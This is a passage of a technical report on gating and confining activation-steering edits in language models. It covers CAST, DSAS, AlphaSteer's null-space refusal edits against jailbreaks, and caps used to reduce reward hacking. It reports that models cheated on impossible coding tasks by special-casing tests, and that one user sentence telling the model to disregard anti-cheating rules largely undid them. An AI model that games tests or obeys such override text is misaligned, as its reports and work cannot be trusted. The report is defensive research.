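
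### "Or" rules and "not" rules

A rule can combine several condition vectors. For example, "if the prompt is hate speech or asks for a legal opinion, refuse" switches the intervention on when the similarity to either vector passes that vector's threshold, and the two checks can happen at different layers. Lee and colleagues tested such rules on five categories: sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice. They made the prompts by rewriting the same ordinary instructions to fit each category, so the categories differed less in wording than the harmful and harmless prompts of the first experiment. They also combined rules that induced refusal in some categories with rules that removed it in others, but the two kinds sometimes interfered with each other.

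An "or" rule, which switches the intervention on when any gate opens, produces more false alarms as gates are added. If each of five gates wrongly opens on 2% of forbidden prompts and the errors are independent, at least one gate opens on about 9.6% of those prompts (1 − 0.98⁵).

A "not" rule reverses the comparison, so the intervention switches on for every prompt that does not match the condition. This can restrict a model to one domain. With a condition vector for health advice, the model refuses any prompt that does not look like a health question. The restriction also worked on four kinds of prompt that were absent from the training data, including gambling and financial advice.

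The reversal also swaps the two kinds of error. Suppose a gate recognises 90% of health questions and mistakes 2% of other prompts for health questions. After the reversal, the model wrongly answers 2% of the other prompts and wrongly refuses 10% of health questions, which are now the forbidden region. A gate that was good enough for an ordinary rule may therefore cause far too much spillover under a "not" rule.

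Restricting a model to one domain works better when that domain is semantically distant from the others. The researchers measured the distance by turning prompts into vectors with a separate sentence model and averaging the cosine distances between the target domain and the rest. Hate speech was relatively distant, and a model restricted to it refused other prompts more reliably than a model restricted to legal opinions. Restricting a model to legal opinions is harder but more useful, because a legal assistant is a more likely product than a hate-speech assistant.

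### Scaling the strength of the intervention

An on/off switch applies the same intervention to a prompt that barely passes the threshold as to one that passes it easily. Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering (DSAS), which first appeared in December 2025, scales the intervention's strength instead. The paper of the same name (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2026) uses three sets of examples. The source set shows the unwanted behaviour and samples the permitted region, the target set shows the wanted behaviour, and the control set samples the forbidden region, with text that the intervention should leave alone.

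The source and target sets determine the steering method, which can be a difference in means or something more elaborate. The source and control sets train the gate. At each layer, the software averages the activations over the tokens of every example and fits a logistic regression, a classifier that turns a weighted sum into a number between 0 and 1:

g(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The main experiment used only 32 examples per set. With so few examples and more than a thousand numbers in each activation, a classifier can separate almost any two groups by chance, so the researchers first reduced the activations to their five main directions of variation.

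While the model runs, each layer's gate reads every token separately and mixes the original activation with the steered one:

h' = (1 − g(h)) h + g(h) T(h)

T(h) is the activation after ordinary steering. If T(h) is h + αv, the formula simplifies to

h' = h + g(h) α v

The scale depends on the token's current activation at that layer, including the effect of any steering at earlier layers. At a strength of 2, a token whose weighted sum w·h + b is 2 has a gate value of 0.88 and moves by 1.76v, while one whose sum is −3 has a gate value of 0.05 and moves by about 0.09v. Unlike CAST's gate, this one never reaches zero, so it always shifts activations slightly on forbidden prompts.

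The researchers tested DSAS on reducing toxic language. For each method, they chose the strength that gave the least toxicity while raising perplexity on Wikipedia text by at most 5% and lowering the MMLU score by at most 3%, both relative to the unsteered model. The table gives the resulting toxicity scores in per cent.

| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
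| Difference in means, always on | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| Difference in means with DSAS | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| CAST | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |

DSAS also improved two other steering methods, and it slowed text generation by 2 to 6% compared with an always-on vector. In a second version, the researchers trained the gate and the steering together, with a penalty for any change in the control activations. On Gemma 2 2B, joint training reduced toxicity to 0.9%, compared with 2.3% when they trained the gate and the same steering method separately. Joint training brought no improvement on Qwen 2.5 7B.

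CAST did badly on Gemma because its gate rarely opened. In these experiments, the gate's best F1 scores on the three models were only 70 to 73%. If the two classes are equally common, a gate that is always open has an F1 score of 67%, from a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%.

It is not settled whether varying the intervention's strength, as DSAS does, works better than switching it on or off, as CAST does. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, tested both on newer models under similar limits, using a version of CAST that checks each new token. On Gemma 3 4B, CAST reduced the share of toxic continuations from 6.5% to 3.7%, and DSAS reduced it to 3.5%. On Qwen 3 1.7B, CAST did better, with 3.6% against 4.1% for DSAS.

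These experiments also don't measure spillover directly. A 3% loss on MMLU, though small for a safety intervention, is large for a region that should stay unchanged, and individual answers can change even when the score doesn't. A weak gate also fails differently from a weak switch, because it can be partly on for every prompt. When the researchers added heavy noise to the training activations, the gate values settled around 0.5, and the method behaved like always-on steering at half strength. They consider this a safe fallback because it is no worse than ordinary steering, but it fails at regional control, since it still steers every forbidden prompt.

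In a small demonstration, the model had to avoid the subject of bananas. The control sentences copied the structure of the banana sentences, so a statement of the banana plant's scientific name was paired with one about the domestic cat. A gate trained on such pairs has to recognise the subject, because sentence structure doesn't separate the two sets. To draw the boundary for syllogisms, an engineer can similarly train the gate on near-boundary pairs like those in the test set.

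### Gates that act on each token

DSAS asks whether a token resembles the text to be steered. Several gates from 2026 ask instead whether the token already shows the wanted behaviour. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, worked with Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B, which they had instructed to be dishonest or dismissive. Their gate computes ρ, the token's position along the steering direction, and leaves the token alone if ρ is above a threshold m. In one version, called Steer-to-Mirror-Projection, a token below the threshold moves by

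2α(m − ρ)

along the steering direction. If m is 0 and α is 1, a token at −0.1 moves by only 0.2 and one at −3 moves by 6. This version preserved general abilities better than adding the same vector to every token did.

In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026) fixed the share of tokens that a method may steer and compared ways of choosing them. Their simpler gate picks the tokens that lie furthest from the wanted behaviour. The other, CLABS, also keeps a running average of how far recent tokens fell short, so it steers more often during a long drift than after a single stray word. When allowed to steer half the tokens, CLABS achieved about 90% of the effect of steering all of them for fear and sadness. On ordinary instructions under toxicity steering, the perplexity of Gemma 2 2B's answers rose from 23.0 to 23.9 with CLABS, to 30.2 when the steered tokens were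 chosen at random and to 41.2 when every token was steered. The running average contributed a modest part of CLABS's benefit. In a separate toxicity test, removing it lowered the reduction in toxicity from 0.24 to 0.21.

GAPS applies a separate gate to each number in the activation. For every position in the vector, it fits one bell curve to the values from toxic examples and another to the values from harmless ones. It changes a number only if its current value is more likely under the toxic curve than under the harmless one. A second test excludes positions that do not reliably separate the two groups. Adding these gates to DSAS reduced the toxic share on Gemma 3 4B from 3.5% to 0.5%.

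Gates that look only for the wanted behaviour do not confine an intervention to a region. A factual answer about roses shows no sign of reasoning by logical form, so a gate that looks for tokens lacking that behaviour would steer it. An engineer who wants both kinds of selectivity can multiply two gates:

h' = h + g(prompt) m(token) α v

The first factor, g, is 1 only for prompts in the permitted region, which limits spillover into forbidden regions. The second, m, selects which tokens in the reply the intervention acts on, which limits damage to the answers it changes.

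Per-token gates are also a poor substitute for the prompt gate because even a small error rate per token means that almost every long answer to a forbidden prompt gets steered somewhere. If a token gate wrongly opens on 2% of tokens, independently, it will steer about 10 tokens in a 500-token answer, and the chance that it steers none is 0.98⁵⁰⁰, or about 1 in 24,000. Most of these errors may be harmless.

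### Why false alarms outnumber correct openings

Suppose 1% of a service's 10,000 requests are in the permitted region. Its gate opens on 90% of permitted requests (the hit rate) and 2% of forbidden ones (the false-alarm rate), so it opens on 90 of the 100 permitted requests and 198 of the 9,900 forbidden ones. Although both rates look good, more than two thirds of the gate's openings are on forbidden requests.

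The same gate gives very different results when permitted requests are more or less common:

| Permitted share of 10,000 requests | Correct openings | Wrong openings | Share of openings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 100 | 98% |
| 10% | 900 | 180 | 83% |
| 1% | 90 | 198 | 31% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 200 | 4% |

If π is the permitted share, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

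share of openings that are correct = πH / (πH + (1 − π)F)

If 1% of requests are permitted and the gate opens on 90% of them, it must open on no more than 0.9% of the other requests for at least half of its openings to be correct.

Researchers usually train and test gates on equal numbers of permitted and forbidden examples, as in the first row. This gate's F1 score is 0.94 on such a set but 0.46 on the service's real traffic. A grid search that maximises F1 on balanced data will therefore choose a threshold that opens the gate too readily wherever permitted requests are rare.

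A wrong opening is not always a changed answer, since some answers survive the push. The share of forbidden answers that change is

spillover = F × (share of forbidden answers that change when the gate opens)

A refusal vector changes nearly all the answers it is applied to. If it changes 90%, a limit of four changed answers in 1,000 requires a false-alarm rate below 0.44%. By the estimates above, Hermes 2 Pro's gate has a false-alarm rate more than three times that, even on easy prompts. A gentler vector allows more false alarms but is usually less effective.

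### Setting the threshold

A reasonable way to set the gate's threshold is to start with the largest acceptable false-alarm rate. The engineer runs a large random sample of forbidden prompts through the model, records the gate's score for each, and places the threshold so that no more than the allowed share exceeds it. With 10,000 prompts and a limit of 0.4%, at most 40 may score above the threshold. The hit rate is then the share of permitted prompts that score above it. If that rate is too low, the gate needs a better layer, better examples or a different test, because moving the threshold can only trade one error for the other. Prompts near the boundary between the regions need a separate check.

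A gate's output can also mislead when someone reads it as a probability. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues tested the DSAS gate on 600 new comments, half of them toxic. It classified 76 to 80% correctly, and its scores were well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the comments with a score of 0.9 were toxic. This calibration holds only when half the comments are toxic. A score of 0.9 means the evidence favours toxicity by 9 to 1. If only 1% of comments are toxic, the prior odds are 1 to 99, so the odds given that score are 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%.

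For a logistic gate, the correction is to lower the constant b by ln 99, or about 4.6. The gates in GAPS have the same weakness because they treat the two groups as equally likely, and Fereidouni and colleagues suggest lowering the starting probability where most contexts are harmless. Either correction also reduces the hit rate. AlphaSteer was developed partly because thresholds are hard to set by hand. It learns an edit designed to be zero on forbidden inputs.

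### Long conversations

CAST checks its condition only while the model reads the prompt. If the condition is met, it adds the behaviour vector at every token of the reply. This takes little compute and keeps the reply consistent, but a false positive affects the whole reply, and CAST cannot switch steering on or off if the reply moves between the permitted and forbidden regions.

If the gate stays open once it opens, the risk of intervening on forbidden messages grows over a conversation. Suppose that all 20 of a user's messages are forbidden and that the gate has a 2% chance of opening wrongly on each. If it resets after every reply, the intervention affects 0.4 replies on average. If it stays open after the first false alarm, it has a 33% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰) of being open by the end, and the intervention affects 3.7 replies on average. These figures assume independent errors, whereas a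 user who triggers one false alarm is likely to write similar messages, but staying open is worse either way. A gate that stays open also applies the intervention when a user begins with a permitted question and then moves to a forbidden subject.

The gate should therefore check each new message and close again after the reply. If it averages activations over the whole conversation, a new 50-token question after 1,950 tokens of earlier text makes up only 2.5% of the average, so the earlier subject will determine whether the gate opens. Using only the activations from the latest message's tokens avoids most of this problem. Those activations still carry information from earlier turns, which the model needs to interpret a short message such as "And is this one valid?"

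Continuous steering can also damage the text. Herbster and colleagues ran conversations of 5 and 10 turns and found that adding the vector to every token made the model repeat itself heavily, both within and across replies. Their per-token gates caused much less repetition and still maintained the wanted behaviour. In *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) improved the vector itself by removing the directions along which unrelated examples also vary. Over 20 turns, the cleaned vector kept a combined score of 80% for concept expression and fluency, while other steering methods drifted. Neither experiment included a forbidden region, so they show only how to limit the damage when the gate is open.

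### Inputs unlike the training examples

A gate learns its boundary from examples, but users also send inputs unlike those examples, such as code, other languages or unexpected subjects. A linear gate scores an input only by which side of the boundary its activation lies on and how far from the boundary it is, so it can give a very confident score to an activation far from every training example.

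How CAST treats an unfamiliar input depends partly on whether its gate opens above or below the similarity threshold. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude, so an activation unrelated to the condition vector will tend to have a similarity close to zero. A gate that opens above the threshold will probably stay closed on such an input, while one that opens below it, as it does for harmful prompts in Hermes 2 Pro and two of the other six models, will probably open. Activations are not random, so this is a reason to test unusual inputs rather than a prediction. "Not" rules, by contrast, are designed to open on unfamiliar prompts.

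Evidence on transfer to new data is limited. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues applied their toxicity gate, without retraining, to 2,000 posts from another dataset in which people had marked the toxic words. Within toxic posts, the gate ranked a toxic token above a non-toxic one 70 to 76% of the time (chance is 50%). This was a mild test because the posts were the same kind of online comments as the training data, and the result is still far from the precision needed when the permitted region is rare.

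As a precaution, the engineer can keep the gate closed on inputs unlike the training examples. This involves storing the training examples' activations, measuring how far new permitted prompts usually lie from the nearest one, and keeping the gate closed on any input that lies much further away. K-CAST, a version of CAST for syllogisms, already bases its gate on the nearest stored examples. The precaution protects the forbidden region but reduces efficacy, since some permitted prompts will also look unfamiliar. The engineer can log the unfamiliar inputs, label them, and add them to the training set.

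## Designing edits that vanish on forbidden inputs

A single formula can replace both the gate and the steering vector if its output shrinks to zero on forbidden inputs. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) presents a method of this kind for making models refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around safety training. As with CAST, the malicious prompts are the permitted region and the harmless ones are the forbidden region.

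### Confining the edit to a null space

Instead of adding the same αv to every activation, AlphaSteer multiplies the activation by a matrix M and adds the result:

h' = h + αMh

The engineer wants Mh to be zero for forbidden activations and equal to the refusal vector v for permitted ones. To meet the first requirement, the software records activations from a large sample of forbidden prompts, the protected prompts, and places them side by side as the columns of a matrix H_f. The requirement is then

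M H_f = 0

This means that every row of M is perpendicular to every protected activation. The vectors with that property form the null space of H_f (strictly, its left null space). To find them, the software computes H_f H_fᵀ, where ᵀ swaps rows and columns, and splits it into perpendicular directions called eigenvectors. Each has an eigenvalue, which equals the sum of the squares of the protected activations' components along that direction. An eigenvalue of zero means that no protected activation extends in that direction at all. If the columns of U are the directions with zero eigenvalues, then

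N = UUᵀ

is a projection that keeps the part of an activation lying in the null space and deletes the rest. Setting M = KN makes the edit zero on every protected activation, whatever K is, because N has already reduced the activation to nothing.

The second requirement determines K. Let the columns of H_p be activations from permitted prompts, and let V consist of the same number of copies of v. The software chooses the K that minimises

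‖K N H_p − V‖² + β‖K N‖²

The first term measures how far the edits on permitted prompts are from v. The second penalises large entries, with a weight β, so that the matrix does not fit accidents of the sample. This is regularised least squares, and it has an exact solution:

K = V H_pᵀ N (N H_p H_pᵀ N + βN)⁺

N H_p is the remainder of the permitted activations after the projection. The product V H_pᵀ N links the target v to the directions that these remainders share. The bracket measures how far the remainders extend in each direction, and dividing by it keeps the edit close to v where the remainders are long. Adding βN reduces K's reliance on directions where the remainders are very short. The symbol ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts a matrix only along the directions where an inverse exists. It is needed because N removes some directions completely. The whole computation took 90 seconds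 for Llama 3.1 8B, while fine-tuning the model to refuse took 20 minutes with the same amount of data.

Since every column of V is the same vector, the solution has a simpler form. M equals vgᵀ for some vector g, so

h' = h + α(g·h)v

The edit always lies along v, and only its size depends on the activation. In this form, AlphaSteer closely resembles the scaled gate of DSAS, except that g·h has no upper or lower limit and is zero by construction on the protected sample. The formula also lets the software store two vectors per layer instead of a matrix of 16.8 million numbers.

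### A three-dimensional example

Suppose activations have three numbers and the protected activations are (4, 1, 0), (1, 3, 0) and (2, 2, 0). They all lie in the plane where the third number is zero, so the null space is the third axis, and N keeps only the third number. Let the permitted activations be (3, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 2), and let v be (2, 0, 0). After projection, both permitted activations become (0, 0, 2). With β = 0, the least-squares solution is g = (0, 0, 0.5), so both permitted activations receive an edit of exactly v.

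| Activation | g·h | Edit at strength 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (6, −5, 0) | 0 | none |
| (6, −5, 0.1) | 0.05 | (0.1, 0, 0) |
| (3, 1, 2) | 1 | (2, 0, 0) |
| (3, 1, 4) | 2 | (4, 0, 0) |
| (3, 1, −2) | −1 | (−2, 0, 0) |

The first activation is far from all three protected samples, but it gets no edit because it lies in their plane. The second lies slightly outside the plane and gets a slight edit. The last row shows a weakness of the linear form, which moves an activation on the other side of the plane in the opposite direction, so a refusal vector would make refusal less likely. Raising β to 2 changes g to (0, 0, 0.4), and the permitted activations receive only 80% of v.

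### Leakage and reach

Real activations do not lie exactly in a plane. If the third protected activation were (2, 2, 0.2), the three would span the whole space, and the eigenvalues would be about 29, 6 and 0.03. None is zero, so the only matrix that satisfies the constraint exactly makes no edits at all. Treating the smallest eigenvalue as zero avoids this problem. The permitted prompts then still get roughly v, and the protected ones get edits of between 3% and 7% of v.

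Sheng and colleagues had about 14,000 protected prompts and, for Llama 3.1 8B, activations of 4,096 numbers, so they faced the same problem. They treated a fixed share of the directions, those with the smallest eigenvalues, as null. A larger share increases the edit's reach by giving it more directions in which to recognise permitted prompts. But it also includes directions in which the activations of harmless prompts are not zero, so the edit affects those prompts too. The table shows the effect of the share on Llama 3.1 8B. "Jailbreaks refused" averages seven kinds of attack, and the utility score averages four tests of ordinary use.

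| Share of directions treated as null | Jailbreaks refused (%) | Utility score | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82 | 67.4 | 81 |
| 30% | 92 | 67.3 | 80 |
| 60% | 92 | 67.3 | 84 |
| 90% | 98 | 63.4 | 78 |
| 99% | 99 | 42.1 | 33 |

The unsteered model refused 49% and had a utility score of 67.1. The choice makes little difference between 30% and 60%. At 99%, the constraint protects only about 41 directions, and the method starts to behave like a constant vector.

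A hard cut-off treats two directions with almost equal eigenvalues in opposite ways if it falls between them. Postmus and Abreu (2024), in *Steering Large Language Models using Conceptors*, used a graded kind of projection, which multiplies the component along a direction with eigenvalue λ by λ/(λ + c) for a chosen constant c. Its complement multiplies the component by c/(λ + c). If c is 1, the complement keeps 1% of the component when the eigenvalue is 100, half when it is 1, and 99% when it is 0.01. Replacing N with this complement would remove the jump, though c would still set the balance between leakage and reach. Postmus and Abreu steered older models towards tasks such as giving antonyms, so their results are not evidence about protecting a region.

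### AlphaSteer's results

Sheng and colleagues tested three models on jailbreaks built from 100 harmful questions, using kinds of attack they had kept out of the training data. They measured utility with AlpacaEval (general instructions), GSM8K and MATH (mathematics), and XSTest (250 harmless questions that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process).

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
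|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks refused: unsteered (%) | 49 | 21 | 25 |
| Jailbreaks refused: constant vector (%) | 100 | 100 | 99 |
| Jailbreaks refused: AlphaSteer (%) | 92 | 97 | 98 |
| Utility: unsteered | 67.1 | 77.6 | 63.8 |
| Utility: constant vector | 29.1 | 19.7 | 2.4 |
| Utility: AlphaSteer | 67.3 | 75.9 | 62.4 |
| XSTest questions answered: unsteered (%) | 92.4 | 97.2 | 82.0 |
| XSTest questions answered: AlphaSteer (%) | 91.2 | 95.6 | 79.2 |

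The refusal vector ruined the models when applied everywhere but did little harm when its size depended on the activation. In the same comparison, CAST scored 0% on both mathematics tests because its gate turned steering on for mathematical problems.

XSTest is the most informative of the four for regional control because its questions lie near the boundary. The drops are net losses of 3, 4 and 7 answers out of 250, so the number of changed answers could be higher. Even the smallest drop is 1.2%, three times the example specification's limit of four changes per 1,000. The mathematics scores come from only 100 questions each, so they can't rule out a loss of several points.

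Some attacks needed nearly the full steering strength. Against one that flips characters in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B refused 2% of the time at a strength of 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at 0.5. Leakage grows in proportion to the strength, so raising it to steer a resistant group of permitted prompts also enlarges every unwanted edit.

### What the guarantee covers

The algebra guarantees a zero edit for the sampled protected activations, and for anything in their span, at the layers where the software sampled them. This guarantee is exact only if every direction in N has an eigenvalue of exactly zero. The software sampled only the last token of each prompt, so the constraint doesn't ensure a zero edit at other tokens if it edits those too.

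A new forbidden prompt is safe from the edit only to the extent that the protected sample covers it. Sheng and colleagues measure coverage as the share of an activation's squared length that lies in the protected directions. For harmless test prompts on Llama 3.1 8B, this share was between 0.959 and 0.993, depending on the layer. The uncovered part therefore has 0.7% to 4.1% of the activation's squared length, or about 8% to 20% of its length. How much of this part becomes an edit depends on g.

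Coverage can extend to subjects missing from the sample. Removing all the mathematical prompts lowered average coverage of mathematical questions only from 0.97 to 0.92, and accuracy stayed within a point or two except for Qwen on GSM8K, where it fell from 95% to 91%. Cutting the whole sample from 14,000 prompts to 3,000 did far more damage, lowering the share of XSTest questions that Llama answered from 91% to 58%. The overall loss was worse with 1,000 prompts.

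This last result shows that an edit can be exactly zero on every protected prompt and still damage the model's answers to other harmless prompts. A thousand activations can span at most 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions, which leaves at least 3,096 directions with eigenvalues of exactly zero. The method usually uses 60% of all directions, or 2,458, so it needs only directions with zero eigenvalues, and the edit is exactly zero on all 1,000 protected prompts. With 14,000 prompts, the guarantee is only approximate, but the edit protects harmless prompts much better.

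*PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) independently tested AlphaSteer and three other steering methods on jailbreaks that had worked on particular models, and then on harmless prompts that shared a jailbreak's structure or its dangerous words. The steered models could wrongly refuse many of these harmless prompts even when their MMLU scores barely changed.

The protected sample should therefore include many prompts from near the boundary. Before generating any text, an engineer can check for leakage by computing g·h on forbidden prompts left out of the sample. The prompts with the largest values most need a full test. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same construction to models that also take images.

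### Removing a direction and making directions orthogonal

Directional ablation is an older and simpler edit that can vanish. It removes an activation's component along a direction u of length 1:

h' = h − (u·h)u

An activation perpendicular to u does not change. The formula has the same form as AlphaSteer's, but here u determines both the size and the direction of the edit. The method does not ensure that forbidden activations are perpendicular to u. In the earlier two-number example, removing the first axis would change the activation of the forbidden question about roses from (3, 3) to (0, 3), which is a large change. Ablation is suitable only if the activations of forbidden prompts have almost no component along u, which an engineer can measure.

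Orthogonalisation adjusts the steering vector before anyone uses it. If w is a direction that the forbidden behaviour depends on, the adjusted vector is

v' = v − [(v·w)/(w·w)] w

and adding it leaves w·h unchanged. For the validity and plausibility vectors that Bertolazzi and colleagues measured, with cosines between 0.48 and 0.64, the adjusted validity vector would keep between 77% and 88% of its length. The cost in strength is therefore modest.

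Unlike a null-space constraint, which limits which inputs receive an edit, orthogonalisation limits which directions the edit changes. The same orthogonalised vector is still added for every input, including forbidden ones, so the forbidden answers stay the same only if later layers compute them from w·h alone, which isn't guaranteed in a nonlinear network. Test results for such vectors have been mixed.

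### Caps and floors

A cap changes an activation only when its component along u exceeds a threshold τ, in which case it reduces the component to τ. A floor raises a component that is too small.

cap: h' = h − max(0, u·h − τ)u

floor: h' = h + max(0, τ − u·h)u

If τ is 3, a cap leaves a component of 2 unchanged and reduces a component of 5 to 3. Unlike an on/off gate, a cap has no jump at the threshold.

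The technique, activation capping, comes from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which studies a direction running from other characters a model can play to its usual assistant persona. Despite the name, the edit in that paper sets a floor on the model's position along this direction, to keep it from drifting too far from the assistant. The edit cut harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss on four capability tests, when applied to 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

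However, that floor probably affects many ordinary replies. The best threshold was the 25th percentile of a large set of responses, many of them by models playing other roles, and it was close to the average for ordinary assistant responses. If those ordinary responses are spread evenly around their average, about half fall below the floor and are edited. To protect a region, an engineer would have to set τ from the forbidden prompts themselves, so that almost none of their activations fall below it.

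### Caps and floors against reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well by a route that the task's designers did not intend. In October 2026, Meek, Cox and colleagues tested caps and floors against reward hacking in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming tasks whose tests contradicted each other, so the model could pass only by cheating, for example by writing special answers for the test cases. The original, solvable versions of the tasks served as a control. In this report's terms, the impossible tasks are the permitted region and the solvable ones are the forbidden region.

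The researchers used differences in means between sentences in which the model declined to hack and sentences in which it planned to, which gave them a direction from declining to hacking. The highest values along this direction predicted a hack better than the average did, which suggested capping the high values. The researchers also trained vectors directly to make honest statements more likely, and built another vector from the model's references to written rules against cheating. All the edits acted at layer 35, on every token of the model's reasoning. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome, out of 60 runs (30 tasks, each tried twice).

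| | Hacked an impossible task | Submitted honest work on an impossible task | Solved a normal task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 27 | 60 | 75 |
| Cap, threshold 0 | 10 | 67 | 75 |
| Cap, threshold −8 | 3 | 72 | 77 |
| Cap, threshold −12 | 0 | 75 | 72 |
| Same direction, constant addition of −4 | 2 | 88 | 70 |
| Trained vector, cap at −8 | 2 | 75 | 63 |
| Trained vector, constant addition of 16 | 0 | 92 | 82 |
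| Rules vector, floor at 16.5 | 10 | 58 | 73 |
| Written rules in the prompt | 2 | 78 | 77 |

Caps on the difference-in-means direction nearly eliminated hacking with no clear loss on normal tasks. Floors did worse. A floor adds something that ordinary reasoning lacks, so it has to act on most tokens, much like constant steering. The best result came from adding a trained vector everywhere, so the comparison does not show that caps are better than constant addition. With only 60 runs, the 90% interval for the unsteered solve rate is 65% to 83%, and most of the differences in the last column could be due to chance. A hack rate of 0% in 60 runs is also compatible with a true rate of about 4%.

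As a side effect, all three caps on the trained vector lowered the solve rate below the unsteered model's, to between 63% and 70%. The difference-in-means direction also mixes declining to hack with finishing the task, because the model usually declines to hack just before it submits its work. Pushing the model away from hacking therefore also pushes it towards finishing, which could help on an impossible task but cut useful effort short on a difficult one.

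Meek and colleagues then tried the method on 309 written tasks unrelated to programming. Adding a trained vector at its highest strength cut hacking from 42% to 6% but raised the share of degenerate answers from 4% to 11%. Constantly adding the difference-in-means vector even affected fiction. In stories about a man asked whether his stereo broke in the post, the man lied 45% of the time without steering, 90% with a strong push towards hacking and 25% with a strong push away from it. If fiction were in the forbidden region, these changes would count as spillover.

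The written rules worked about as well as most of the steering. But most of their benefit disappeared when the researchers added one sentence to the user's message telling the model to disregard any rule that prevented it from passing the tests. This is a reason to consider editing activations even when a prompt does well in ordinary tests. The researchers studied only one model and did not measure how many individual answers changed on the solvable tasks.

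### When a flat boundary cannot separate the regions

A linear edit that is zero on a set of activations is also zero on everything they span. In the two-number example, the forbidden question about roses is at (3, 3), so a null-space edit must be zero on the whole line through (0, 0) and (3, 3). The syllogisms that the model answered by believability are at (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), on the same line, so the edit would have no effect on the prompts it is meant to change. A gate that opens when the second number is below 2.5 would separate these prompts from the forbidden one. Appending a constant 1 to every activation solves the problem in this case, because the boundary no longer has to pass through the origin.

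No flat boundary helps if one group lies between two clusters of the other. Suppose that examples of the unwanted behaviour are at (0, 0) and examples of the wanted behaviour are at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The two groups have the same mean, so the difference in means is zero and gives no direction at all. Abdullaev, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Kernelized Activation Steering*, address this problem with a score based on closeness to individual examples:

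score(x) = average of k(x, b) over wanted examples b − average of k(x, a) over unwanted examples a

k(x, y) = exp(−|x − y|² / 2σ²)

The kernel k is 1 when two activations coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by σ. The software moves the activation in the direction that raises the score fastest. This direction is towards wanted examples and away from unwanted ones, with nearby examples having the most influence. An activation at (0.5, 0) therefore moves towards (2, 0), and one at (−0.5, 0) moves towards (−2, 0). With a linear kernel, k(x, y) = x·y, the method reduces to the difference in means.

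On Mistral 7B, the kernel method raised the average probability of the desired answer across six behaviours from 32% to 81%, while the difference-in-means method raised it to 66%. On Gemma 2 9B the gap was smaller, with 84% for the kernel method and 81% for difference in means. Steering lowered general ability in every setting in this test. On Gemma, the average score over five benchmarks fell from 72% to between 57% and 60%.

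One reason may be that the edit does not vanish. The slope of the score falls to zero far from all the examples, which would help protect a region, but Abdullaev and colleagues rescale each step to a fixed length. An activation that resembles none of the examples still moves as far as any other, and only the direction depends on the activation. An engineer could make the edit vanish by leaving out the rescaling, or by computing the score between permitted and forbidden examples and using it as a gate, but they tested neither method.

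Flexible edits also take more computation and are easier to get wrong. The kernel method compares each activation with every stored example, and the paper's jailbreaking test used 256 of them. An approximation with 64 reference points reduced the method's success at jailbreaking Llama 3.1 8B from 94% to 3%. When Sheng and colleagues replaced AlphaSteer's linear map with a small neural network, refusals of jailbreaks rose from 92% to 93%, but the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model answered fell from 91% to 64%. Overfitting to the training examples probably caused the drop.

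## A complete case: weakening the pull of believable conclusions in logic

Most tests of the methods described so far involved refusals, toxic language or cheating. In a study published in the AAAI conference proceedings in March 2026, Valentino and colleagues targeted a reasoning shortcut, the tendency to judge a syllogism by how believable its conclusion is. They tried to make eight small open models judge by logical form instead. Accuracy rose considerably in several models, but the results don't show whether those models reasoned differently.

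### A dataset that separates validity from believability

Valentino and colleagues generated about 16,000 arguments from 24 logical schemes, such as "All A are B; all B are C; so all A are C". A program filled in the letters with nouns from WordNet, a database that records which categories contain which. The arguments are of four types:

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
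| Valid | All apples are edible fruits; all edible fruits are fruits; so all apples are fruits | All apples are vegetations; all vegetations are institutions; so some apples are institutions |
| Invalid | All apples are edible fruits; all apples are fruits; so all edible fruits are fruits | All apples are institutions; all vegetations are institutions; so all apples are vegetations |

If most of the valid arguments had believable conclusions, a vector built from them would mix validity with believability. Bertolazzi and colleagues suspect that ordinary text has this imbalance, and that models learn from it to judge validity by believability. Generated arguments are oddly worded, so the results may not carry over to arguments that people write.

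The researchers used 2,400 arguments to build the vectors and gates and another 2,400 to test them, and each set had equal numbers of every type. The models had to give their verdicts without first writing out any reasoning.

### Using probes to choose a layer

To decide where to intervene, the researchers recorded the models' activations at each layer after the models had read an argument. For every layer, they trained one linear probe to predict whether the argument was valid and another to predict whether it was plausible. A probe's accuracy shows how easily a simple classifier can read that information from the layer. Both kinds of probe were most accurate about three quarters of the way through the layers, so the researchers edited the activations in that area, at the last token of the prompt.

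The two peaks coincide, which complicates regional control. An edit made there falls where both validity and plausibility are easiest to read, and the two directions are similar.

Probes can narrow the choice of layer but can't settle it, because a probe may detect information that later layers never use. Bertolazzi and colleagues tested layers more directly. They added a validity vector at one layer at a time and counted how many answers flipped. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the vector had almost no effect at early layers and flipped nearly every answer at some late layers.

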